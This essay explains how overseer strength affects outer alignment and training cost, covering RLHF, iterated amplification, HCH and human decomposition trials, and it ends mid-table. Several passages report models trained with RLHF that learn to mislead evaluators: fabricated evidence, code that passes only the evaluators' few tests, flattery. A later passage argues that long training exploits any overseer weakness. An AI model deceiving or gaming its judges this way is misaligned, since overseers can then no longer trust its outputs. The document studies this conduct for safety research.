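# What stronger overseers add to outer alignment and what they cost in training

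## Why better judgement of an AI in training costs more

Companies that build AI language models usually train them in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict very large quantities of text. In the second, an *overseer* judges what the model produces, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more of what the overseer rates highly. The overseer may be a person, another model or both. The labels, scores or example answers that the overseer supplies are the *training signal*.

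This kind of training can aim a model only as well as the overseer judges its work. An overseer who misses a bug in a program rewards the model for writing it. Researchers have therefore proposed stronger overseers, who catch more of what is wrong, such as a scarce expert, a person working with an AI assistant, or a large group of people who divide a hard question among themselves. All of these cost more per judgement than a hired rater working for three minutes, and a training run can need a great many judgements. Much of the research on stronger overseers therefore also looks at how to use them sparingly.

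### How a model comes to learn what the judge approves of

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have people evaluate a batch of the model's outputs, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those evaluations. Over many rounds, the original model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model because having people evaluate every output would cost too much.

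Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished three standards involved in an RLHF run. The first is true correctness, which is what the developers want. Establishing it typically takes expert evaluators with no time limit, often several per item, which is too expensive for training at scale. The second is human approval, the judgement individual people give when they have a few minutes. It is cheaper, but hurried evaluators overlook subtle errors and tend to accept answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The third is the automatic training reward, which is the cheapest. Developers derive it from human approval, so it inherits the same weaknesses.

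The training algorithm has no access to whether an answer is correct, so it rewards what raters accept. Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept a wrong answer 30% of the time when it stands alone and 60% of the time when it comes with a confident quotation. Adding a quotation then earns more reward on average. When the right answer is hard to find, inventing a quotation is an easier way to get a high score, so training will push the model to invent them, even if it has no intention to deceive anyone.

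### The Wen study and what researchers have found since

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in an ordinary RLHF pipeline, when nobody steers the model toward deception. They used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's test cases.

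The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on evaluations of arguments from that task, and the other on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

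Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The key measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

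| Setting | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before RLHF | False-positive rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading answers before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not put in less effort. After RLHF, the model fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that failed the benchmark but passed the few tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness as a check, correctness rose and the false-positive rate grew far less.

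These numbers are old and disputed. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A more serious problem is that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found when they checked the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model in training saw only about the first 482 tokens of the story, which by their estimate left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. It therefore could not learn to answer those questions correctly, and the reward models could reward only what sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward-model setting with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

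The critics tested only that one setting and did not repeat the human study. In a control run, they kept the newer model but went back to the truncated texts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but correctness did not fall as it had in the original result. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it may not be the whole reason the original model got worse. In programming, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of the effect.

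The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the team behind the 2024 paper. They argued that people short of time cannot check a long article against every answer, so a judge without the article is a fair model of real supervision. Such a judge is a reasonable model of a very weak overseer, but a poor model of the "standard" practice that the 2024 paper claimed to study. The size of the effect under normal conditions remains unknown.

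The direction of the effect has better support, and Chandna and colleagues accept it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating rose to more than 80%, while all four measured kinds of misleading language became more frequent, including weasel words and paltering (misleading with true statements). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps, though a reward that ignores truth is an extreme case. The effect has also appeared in a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language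 Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses this episode alongside earlier evidence that human raters prefer responses that match the user's beliefs.

### Outer alignment and training competitiveness

If weak judgement produces models that please weak judges, the obvious remedy is better judgement, but developers may not be able to afford it. The usual terms for discussing both the remedy and its cost come from Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2020 paper, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared training proposals on four criteria.

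An objective, meaning whatever the training rewards, is *outer aligned* if a model that did perfectly on it would be a model we want. Approval from people who have three minutes to judge each answer to a hard question is not outer aligned, because a model could do perfectly by giving answers that hurried people always accept.

*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing all of that lead. The other two criteria are inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues the objective it was trained on, and performance competitiveness, whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

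A large budget is not enough to pass the competitiveness test, because the test is about keeping a lead. A team six months ahead of its rivals that waits six months for expert judgements has lost its lead, even if the experts work for free. A team two years ahead could tolerate the same delay, and the delay matters less if rivals have to wait as well.

### What the judgements in a training run cost

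A simple formula is enough to compare most proposals. Let *N* be the number of outputs that need a judgement and *p* the share that goes to the strong overseer, at a cost of c_strong each. A *proxy grader*, meaning any cheaper judge that stands in for the strong one, handles the rest at c_cheap each. Then

total cost = *N* × [*p* × c_strong + (1 − *p*) × c_cheap] + computation

With hours in place of dollars, the same formula gives working time.

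Suppose an expert judges 100,000 outputs, spending 30 minutes on each at $100 an hour. (The general reward model in the Wen study learned from 38,716 comparisons, so 100,000 is a plausible number.) The work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, and cost $5 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it would have more trouble finding the expert time. A hundred experts working full time would need about three months, assuming a hundred people with the right knowledge exist and are available.

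If the experts judge only 2% of the outputs, the work takes 1,000 hours and costs $100,000, and the same hundred people each work ten hours. The proxy grader judges the other 98,000 outputs, which adds $980, assuming one cent per output.

The cost of hurried human judgement falls in between. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators in their reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. 100,000 three-minute judgements would take 5,000 hours and, at those rates, cost between $150,000 and $300,000. The hypothetical expert would cost roughly 17 to 33 times as much.

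Better judgement can also take more computation, particularly when it means reading more. Chandna and colleagues used about eight Nvidia A100 processors for three days for each run with the full stories. Their academic budget limited them to one run at a time, and they often waited days for the hardware.

### Savings that keep the objective and savings that replace it

The formula leaves out how a saving affects the model, and two plans that cost nearly the same can train it toward different objectives. Suppose the experts judge 2,000 outputs and the developers train on those 2,000 alone. The objective is still the experts' approval, but the model gets less information about it. Now suppose the developers use the same 2,000 judgements to build a grader and train the model against the grader's scores on the other 98,000 outputs. For those outputs, the objective is now the grader's score, and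 a perfect model would be one that gets the highest scores from the grader, even where the grader is wrong.

Hubinger's definition of outer alignment has very different implications for these plans. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* gives a more formal version, in which an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what humans want. By infinite data, Hubinger means that the model gives the best possible answer on every input it ever meets, including those after training. A plan that only reduces the amount of data doesn't change this optimum, so on paper it doesn't weaken outer alignment.

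A real training run stops at 2,000 judgements. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger stressed that developers learn from training only that a model did well on the cases they sampled. Two models can agree with the expert on all 2,000 cases and still disagree with each other on the next one. In the 2020 paper, he similarly acknowledged that two of his proposed training methods with the same theoretical limit might behave quite differently on finite data. In his terms, a harmful answer on an unsampled case is then a failure of robustness or inner alignment, not of outer alignment.

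The definition helps with a practical choice because it indicates how to improve a training run that has too few expert judgements. Adding expert judgements brings the model closer to the expert, whereas more training against a fixed grader brings it closer to the grader, and past some point that can move it further from the expert. Some readers have nevertheless concluded that the definition is not much use. One objection, in the discussion of *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, is that an optimum that depends on data nobody can obtain is little guide to any model people will actually train. That objection is fair as far as prediction goes.

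If developers keep sending a grader model's doubtful cases to an expert and retrain the grader on the answers, its scores may converge on the expert's. How close they get depends on how many expert judgements the developers keep paying for.

### When a better signal pays for itself

Hubinger gave two reasons to doubt that stronger oversight only adds to the expense of training. First, judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, so a person's approval could carry more information per example than a mechanical comparison with a reference answer, and the model might learn faster from it. Second, if a model must pass a safety check before anyone uses it, training it on the overseer's checks takes more of the overseer's time but makes the model more likely to pass. He added that an automatic comparison made by a powerful language model could be informative too, and that a model trained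 on the check might learn to pass it without being safe.

The rerun of the Wen study supports the idea more concretely. With the cut texts, the model learned almost nothing about answering the questions, so the developers saved on reading but got a useless model. With the full stories, the model could learn the task. Chandna and colleagues restored the text for both the model and the reward model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the better-informed judge. But a judge that has not read the story cannot reward an answer for being right, however many judgements the developers buy. On tasks like this, developers may have to pay c_strong to train the model at all. The argument is much weaker when a quick rater can already tell good work from bad, because the extra half hour then adds little that the model could learn from.

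## HCH and iterated amplification

Paying for an expert's time helps only if the expert can judge the work in the time available, and some tasks are too big for any one person. For example, two competing designs for a city's transit system differ in cost, routes, reliability and disruption from construction, and a single reviewer is unlikely to weigh all of these well. Developers could instead train a model on the outcomes of real transit systems, but each new outcome would take about ten years to arrive.

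Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used this example in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to motivate *iterated amplification*, a training method they developed at OpenAI. The overseer is still a person, but has help from copies of the model being trained.

### A person who consults the model

Let M be the model and H the person. In Hubinger's notation, *Amp(M)* is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. To choose between the two transit designs, H might ask one copy of M to compare their costs and another to look for risks, then read both answers and decide. Developers train M to imitate the answers Amp(M) produces. As M improves, it gives H better help, so Amp(M) produces better answers, which developers use to train M further.

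An untrained M is useless as an assistant, so at first Amp(M) is just H working alone, and M learns to answer as H would. In the next round, H consults copies of this trained M, which is roughly the same as having a team of human assistants. One round later, each of those assistants has assistants too. Every round adds a level to the tree of people that M imitates.

If M learned perfectly, this process would settle at a fixed point where M = Amp(M), meaning that M alone gives the same answer H would give after consulting M. Paul Christiano named this limit *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who can consult people, each of whom can consult further people, and so on. Hubinger notes that training would need unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time to reach HCH exactly.

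### What the tree would cost

HCH has no fixed size, but even a modest version is far too expensive to build out of real people. Suppose each person may consult five others and the tree has six levels below the person at the root. The number of people is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

If each of them works for 15 minutes, one question takes about 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half working years. At $100 an hour, that is about $490,000. A training run with 100,000 questions would cost $49 billion, compared with $5 million for the single expert who spent half an hour on each output. A seventh level would multiply the cost by five.

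### Why Hubinger thinks the tree is a good target

Hubinger's argument is about the source of optimisation, the search that selects some answers over others. In ordinary RLHF, the training algorithm does this search and reinforces whatever raters accept. HCH consists entirely of people, whom developers can choose and instruct. Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation then comes from people trying to answer well, and none from, say, ideas that spread through the tree because they are catchy.

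He grants that the people might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and suggests possible remedies without working them out. The accidental case is harder to dismiss, because human societies also consist entirely of people and regularly do things that no sensible member would have chosen. In a tree of 19,531 people, a persuasive but wrong argument could start near the bottom and pass upwards from answer to answer, and nobody would see enough of the tree to notice.

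Developers can respond with stricter instructions, but these also limit what the tree can do. A tree of people who may answer only arithmetic questions is very safe but useless for planning a transit system. The claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little without a statement of how capable the tree is.

Search is the most awkward case. In the comments on his post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William_S (2019) pointed out that a person in the tree could search all possible answers for the one that scores highest on "how good is this answer?" Such a search can find an answer that merely looks good to whoever does the scoring, which is the same problem RLHF has. Developers could tell people to run only limited searches, but William_S thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and would first require working out what a safe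 limited search looks like.

Hubinger's argument still gives HCH an advantage over most training targets, because we know what its parts are and can reason about how they interact. But the argument holds only if the people in the tree can work without open-ended search, and nobody has shown that such a tree could handle the hardest tasks.

### Tasks that may not break into parts

A mathematician may think about a problem for months before the solution suddenly comes to mind, and be unable to say where it came from. Because they can't describe the steps, they can't hand them to an assistant. Hubinger treats this as a threat to performance competitiveness. If advanced AI requires flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, a model that imitates HCH will be unable to do some of the work people want from it, even if it is aligned.

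His reply is that breaking down problems is a skill, and that only the people who supply the training data need to have it. Christiano and colleagues add that if ten copies of M working together do even 10% better than one copy, their answer is worth imitating, and the gains can accumulate over many rounds. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not split into pieces that run in parallel. They also have no office politics, and human organisations often outperform individuals despite having them.

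These replies work for problems where assistance helps a little. If solving a problem requires an insight that no subquestion brings closer, Amp(M) does no better than M and training stalls. M doesn't have to solve problems the way the tree does. The decomposition only generates training data, and M may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. These can make M much faster than the tree, but they don't supply correct answers that the tree never found. The tree could resort to trying every possible solution, but this usually takes far too much computation and brings back the trouble with search. How well real people decompose problems is an empirical question, and the experiments on it came later.

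### How distillation avoids building the tree

During training, developers pay for one person at a time instead of assembling all 19,531, and copies of M stand in for everyone below that person. M then learns to produce directly what H and the copies produced together, a step called *distillation*.

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method requires a person who can do very small pieces of the task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and who can split larger pieces into smaller ones. For example, they might split "defend this network" into "consider attacks on the servers", "consider attacks on the routers" and "consider how the two might interact". Training starts with the small pieces and moves on to larger ones as M becomes able to help.

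The saving in H's time is large because each level takes as much of it as the one before. Suppose developers collect 10,000 answers from H for each of the tree's seven levels, counting the root. At 15 minutes each, the 70,000 answers take 17,500 hours. In that time, the full tree could answer fewer than four questions.

The saving comes with a loss of accuracy, because M's mistakes become part of the help that H receives. If M gets 99% of subquestions right and an answer depends on five of them, Amp(M) is right about 95% of the time. If a model copied those answers faithfully, the next level up would be right only 78% of the time, and the level after that 28%. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that H never catches one. But it shows why M has to be very reliable on small questions before its answers to large ones are worth much.

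### Four processes that run in parallel

Even 17,500 hours is a lot of human time, so Christiano and colleagues added a second saving. They trained another model, H′, to predict what the person would do, and used H′ to generate nearly all of the training data. Their system runs four processes at once:

1. The software draws a question Q, and H answers it with M's help. H asks a subquestion, M answers it, and H asks another, up to a fixed number k. H then gives a final answer A. The software stores the whole transcript: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
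2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The software draws many more questions, and H′ answers them with M's help, in the role that H played before.
4. M trains on the questions and answers from the third process.

H′ should need far less data than M, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But the developers have to keep collecting transcripts from H and updating H′ until training ends, because H responds differently as M's subanswers improve from gibberish to mostly right.

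### An example: permutation powering

One of the test tasks is permutation powering. A permutation σ is a fixed rearrangement, such as shuffling a deck of cards the same way every time. The card in position x moves to position σ(x) after one shuffle and is in position σᵏ(x) after k shuffles. M receives the complete description of a shuffle for a deck of up to 64 cards and has to find σᵏ(x) for values of k from 2 to 63.

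H can look up the result of a single shuffle and always gets the right answer. For anything longer, H follows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, H asks M where that card is after six shuffles, and M answers "position 40". H then asks where a card in position 40 is after six more, and M answers "position 12". Finally, H looks up where one shuffle sends a card in position 12, finds position 33, and gives that as the answer. The original question and H's answer become a training example for M.

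This works only if M can already handle six shuffles. M learned to do that from questions that H split into two sets of three. H can work out three shuffles without M by looking up each one. M therefore learns two and three shuffles first, then four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The trained M answers a 63-shuffle question directly, while someone applying the rules by hand would have to work through 31 questions and look up 63 single shuffles.

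The example also shows why H′ needs little training. H only halves the number of shuffles, asks twice, and looks up one more shuffle if the number was odd. This procedure works for every deck, and H′ never needs to see the full description of the shuffle. M's task is harder because each deck comes with a new random shuffle, so M has to learn a general method for working out the result. The whole training run used 7,000 queries to H.

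### What the experiment found

Christiano and colleagues ran the method on five such tasks. They wrote a short program for each task to serve as H, and they call this program the decomposition oracle.

| Task | What M has to work out | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after repeated rearrangement | 7,000 |
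| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning, with the correct answer attached to every question. That took tens of millions of examples. Amplification also solved the tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown, although M received no correct answers from outside the process. If each item took a person 15 minutes, 24,000 queries would take 6,000 hours, whereas ten million worked answers would take 2.5 million hours.

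Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the software ran both M and H′ between three and ten times. M then trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. The researchers generated answers on a separate machine while M trained, which kept the elapsed time the same. This is a good result for training competitiveness, because a team that can afford the extra hardware loses little of its lead.

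They also had M process each deck or network once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster without changing what M learns to imitate.

### What the experiment leaves open

According to OpenAI's announcement, the researchers left using a real person for later because it would have introduced complications. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether people can decompose interesting tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it.

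The researchers also expect far more queries on realistic tasks, where predicting H might take a high-quality language model. Developers now routinely start from such models, which should reduce the number of transcripts that H′ needs, but the 2018 results can't be used to estimate by how much. M also has to be good at the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, so both have to appear in training. For permutation powering, they chose the numbers of shuffles so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. For a transit system, someone would have to work out which thousands of minor questions to include in the training data.

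The paper argues that learning to decompose should continue to take much less training than learning the whole task, since splitting a question is easier than answering it. That is plausible for splitting questions, but less so for combining the answers when this involves value judgements. Comparing transit designs, for example, requires deciding how much a cost in 20 years matters next to a cost today, and which risks are acceptable. M can't learn how to weigh these things from anything outside the process, because the goal exists only in the way H combines the answers.

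H′ therefore stands in for the person in the part of the work that depends on the person's values. In the toy tasks, H follows a fixed rule that H′ can learn exactly. An H′ that gave slightly too little weight to distant harms would make the same mistake at every level, and M would learn it as if it were H's own view. New transcripts can correct this only if they include enough cases where distant harms determine the answer.

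### Letting the model play the human

Hubinger describes a simpler way to save human time. Developers let M take H's role in Amp(M) for a fixed share of questions, or whenever M is confident, instead of training a separate H′. He calls this procedure "effectively the same" and refers to his 2019 post *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, a design for approximating HCH that adds a debate-like adversary to the amplification step.

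The claim is partly right. HCH is still a fixed point, because letting M play the human changes nothing if M already answers exactly as HCH would. The practical question is whether a model that starts out wrong will learn to answer as HCH would, which depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

Suppose H answers 10% of questions and M answers the other 90% in H's place. If M's mistakes are random, they do little harm. For example, if M gets a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time, with a different wrong answer each time, then 73% of the training data for those questions is correct (assuming H is always right). The correct answer is by far the most common one, so a model that learns to give the most common answer will be right.

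Now suppose M always makes the same mistake, such as underestimating construction costs because it learned from published forecasts that do. The training data for cost questions is then 90% wrong, and the wrong answers all agree. If M gives the most common answer, it never corrects the mistake. If it picks answers in proportion to how often they appear in the data, its error rate falls by only a tenth per round and takes 22 rounds to drop below 10%. Developers could fix this particular case by counting each of H's answers ten times, so that they outweigh M's.

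Routing questions by confidence is riskier. A model that confidently underestimates costs will never send a cost question to H, so there are no correct answers to count ten times. The answer to every larger question that depends on costs will then contain the same mistake. The model has reached a fixed point other than HCH, and more training of the same kind will leave it there.

Sending a small random share of all questions to H, however confident M is, would break the deadlock for common questions but would help much less with rare ones. If H sees a random 1% of questions, and a certain kind comes up ten times in the whole run, there is about a 90% chance that H never sees one.

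*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing a theoretical paper on imitation learning, offers a better rule for when to ask the human for help. The learner tracks several models that are all plausible given what it has seen, and asks when their predictions of what the human would do differ, rather than relying on one model's confidence. The post aims to limit what a learned model with goals of its own could accomplish, but warns that eliminating such models in practice may still be hard. The rule helps with ordinary mistakes as long as at least one of the plausible models gets the question right. If the models were all trained on the same optimistic cost forecasts, their predictions would match and the learner would not ask H.

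M can therefore replace H without changing the result only if M's mistakes are scattered or H sees enough of the systematic ones.

### Judging answers instead of writing them

In everything described so far, H has to produce answers for M to copy. In *approval-based amplification*, M gives an answer and H, again with help from M, rates it. If writing an answer takes 15 minutes and rating one takes three, developers can collect five ratings in the time H would need to write one answer.

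Whether M learns more from five ratings than from one worked answer depends on how good M already is. A rating of "good" or "bad" contains at most one bit of information, while a worked answer trains M on every word. But ratings apply to what M actually did, including mistakes that H would never have thought to demonstrate.

William_S expected M to learn faster from imitation than from ratings when it starts from good human data, because it doesn't have to find a good answer by itself. He expected the reverse when the human examples are poor or M has trouble reproducing them. For illustration, suppose H takes three minutes to rate an attempt and 15 minutes to write an answer. If one in 1,000 of M's attempts is good, H will need about 50 hours of rating to find the first good one. If half are good, H will need about six minutes.

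In William_S's version of imitation, Amp(M) scored many candidate answers and M was then trained on the best. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied in the comments that this was a form of reinforcement learning, and that plain imitation would simply have Amp(M) answer the question and train M on the result. Shah's version needs only one run of Amp(M) per example, instead of one per candidate answer.

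*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which saves even more human effort. It uses a reward model, as RLHF does, but the user gives feedback with the help of models trained earlier in the same way. In Hubinger's terms, developers train a reward model on the judgements of Amp(M), then train M to score highly on it.

Like approval, this approach needs feedback but no worked answers, and the reward model means people don't have to rate every output. Hubinger adds that it can teach long tasks where the reward comes only at the end, which approval of single steps may handle badly. But the reward model has to work for many vaguely defined tasks, including helping people judge other tasks, which may take a lot of feedback.

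### What the cheaper signals do to the target

With either of these methods, training no longer moves M towards HCH. Imitation rewards M for a persuasive wrong answer only if Amp(M) would have given it too, whereas approval-based training rewards M whenever H approves, even if the answer doesn't deserve it. H relies on M's help while judging, so if M has learned to win undeserved approval, it is also advising H on what to approve.

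In the limit that Hubinger worked out, people alternate with models all the way down the tree, and each model maximises the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. He thinks it is difficult to guarantee that such a tree is outer aligned. He calls the alignment of the corresponding tree for recursive reward modelling a very open question, because that tree contains models that pursue learned rewards and nobody knows what those models would do in the limit.

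Wei Dai raised a practical form of this worry in the comments on William_S's post. If the overseer has any weakness, a long enough training run will find an answer that exploits it, and M will eventually give that answer all the time. William_S agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem if the person being imitated runs searches. He suggested two possible remedies and described both as unproven. The overseer could spend more computation on each new answer as the number of answers grows, or it could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Either would reduce the saving, since the first makes every judgement take more computation and the second discards good answers that H has already spent effort assessing.

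Approval can lead back to HCH if H rates each answer by how close it is to the answer H would have given before seeing it. But H then has to work out an answer before rating one, so each rating again takes the 15 minutes, plus the time for the comparison.

Hubinger also considers training M partly by imitation and partly on a reward, then gradually reducing the weight of the reward to zero. The reward could speed up the early stages, and the target at the end would still be HCH. He is unsure how much of what M learned from the reward would last. M may keep behaviour that a tree of people could also have produced, but the last stage of training will tend to remove anything else, in which case the developers will have spent resources on reward training with no lasting effect.

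## Trials of decomposition with real people

In the 2018 amplification experiments, short programs split up the tasks, which a person would do in the real method. Two organisations then ran trials with people. OpenAI trained a model to summarise novels, using feedback from people who had read only short pieces of text. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had people check arguments one step at a time without seeing the other steps. The results date from 2019 to 2021, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026. But people read no faster now, so the trials are still some evidence of how much time human judgement takes and what it misses.

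### Summarising a book from its parts

To judge a summary of a novel properly, someone has to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that this took their labellers (the people they paid to write and judge summaries) more than 12 hours on average. Writing a summary took another hour or more. They designed a training method that avoids this:

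1. Software cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book has around 200.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees summaries of earlier passages, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. An average book has about 20 of these second-level summaries.
4. The model repeats this, usually twice more, until one summary covers the whole book.

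The labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model. At every level, labellers saw only the text the model had worked from, either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries, and judged each summary against that text.

### Where the saving came from

The team estimated that reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 50 times as long as making one small judgement or writing one example summary. In the time needed for 100,000 of these small tasks, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

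Splitting the book saves time only because the model writes all the lower-level summaries that a labeller relies on, much as copies of M do in amplification. A labeller judging the final summary of a very long novel therefore reads only a few pages. Without the model, people would need almost 22 hours to summarise all 200 passages, at about 6.5 minutes to read and summarise each one, while one person could read the whole book and summarise it in about 13 hours.

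Comparing summaries took even less time. When labellers compared three summaries of the same passage, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes. Early on, a comparison improved the model about as much as a written example. A model trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons performed about as well as one trained on 10,000 examples. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than examples alone, even without counting the time it saved.

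### What went wrong at the level of the book

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used strong overseers, who read the whole book. They took 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data, and had two labellers read each one. The labellers wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that the best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. The average human-written summary got about a 6, and most of the model's summaries scored well below that. People who had read the whole book also gave the model significantly lower ratings than people who saw only the pieces gave it on any of the small tasks.

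Many summaries read like lists of events. The model often confused characters, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model's summary reported a marriage proposal. The passage alone doesn't make clear which is meant. Once the proposal is in the summary, a labeller at the next level has no reason to object to it, because it appears in the text they were given.

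Other information disappears because no single piece of it looks important. A novel may build up resentment between two people through dozens of small remarks, none of which belongs in a summary of its passage. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. The training method also rewarded each summary separately, so a passage summary that left out the clue was not penalized when the final summary made no sense.

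This is a problem with outer alignment as well as with the model's abilities. Even a model that wrote the best possible summary of every text it was given could produce a poor summary of the book. The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the full passage it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original when something seemed wrong. They decided against this partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and partly because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' task harder. Models can now read a whole novel at once, which removes the first obstacle, but labellers would still need extra time to look things up, and someone would have to decide how much checking to pay for.

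More training at the higher levels did not fix the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and one second-level summary of them did about as well as a model trained on the whole tree. The last whole-tree model was worse than the one before it, and the team could not rule out a software bug. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so the model's mistakes had made the human judgements less reliable too.

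A small side experiment suggests that much of the lost information was recoverable. The final summaries contained the correct answers to only 10 of 100 questions about stories. When the researchers reran the whole process with the question attached at every step, they got 29 correct answers, but the model had to go through the entire book again for each question.

A person in Amp(M) would ask such questions when needed. In the book trial, software split the text by a fixed procedure, but in Ought's trials people had to work out how to split the task themselves.

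### Ought's trials

Ought (2018) described its approach, *factored cognition*, as breaking the work of answering a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. In the early experiments, participants split a task, passed the parts to others and combined the results. Ought reported in *What we do and why* (2019) that any task of interesting complexity required an extremely large tree of work. In March 2019 the team switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers.

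In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. One answer came from an honest expert and the other from one who was trying to mislead the judge. Both experts could read the whole review, while the judge could read no more than 650 characters in total. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two more competing answers, and a new judge chose between those in the same way.

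These trees grew too large as well. After more than two months, 22 people had worked on 195 assignments in one tree, and it was still unfinished. By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a total of at least 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. Participants had not found good general strategies by playing, so staff would have to design them. Even skilled participants made mistakes, so several people would have to do each piece of work.

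Most people can read a music review in a few minutes, but here the review stood in for a text too long or too technical for any judge. If checking a single page can keep 22 people busy for two months, the work needed to check something much harder is a serious concern. Ought also looked at whether a model could do the splitting, which is H′'s job in amplification. On estimation questions such as how many cells a frog has, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, matched the human steps 15% of the time.

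### One step of an argument at a time

The next experiment, in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was much simpler and used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

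Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, and others whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates and counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements in all, but did not report how many people made them. They compared the full arguments with two simpler versions:

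| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
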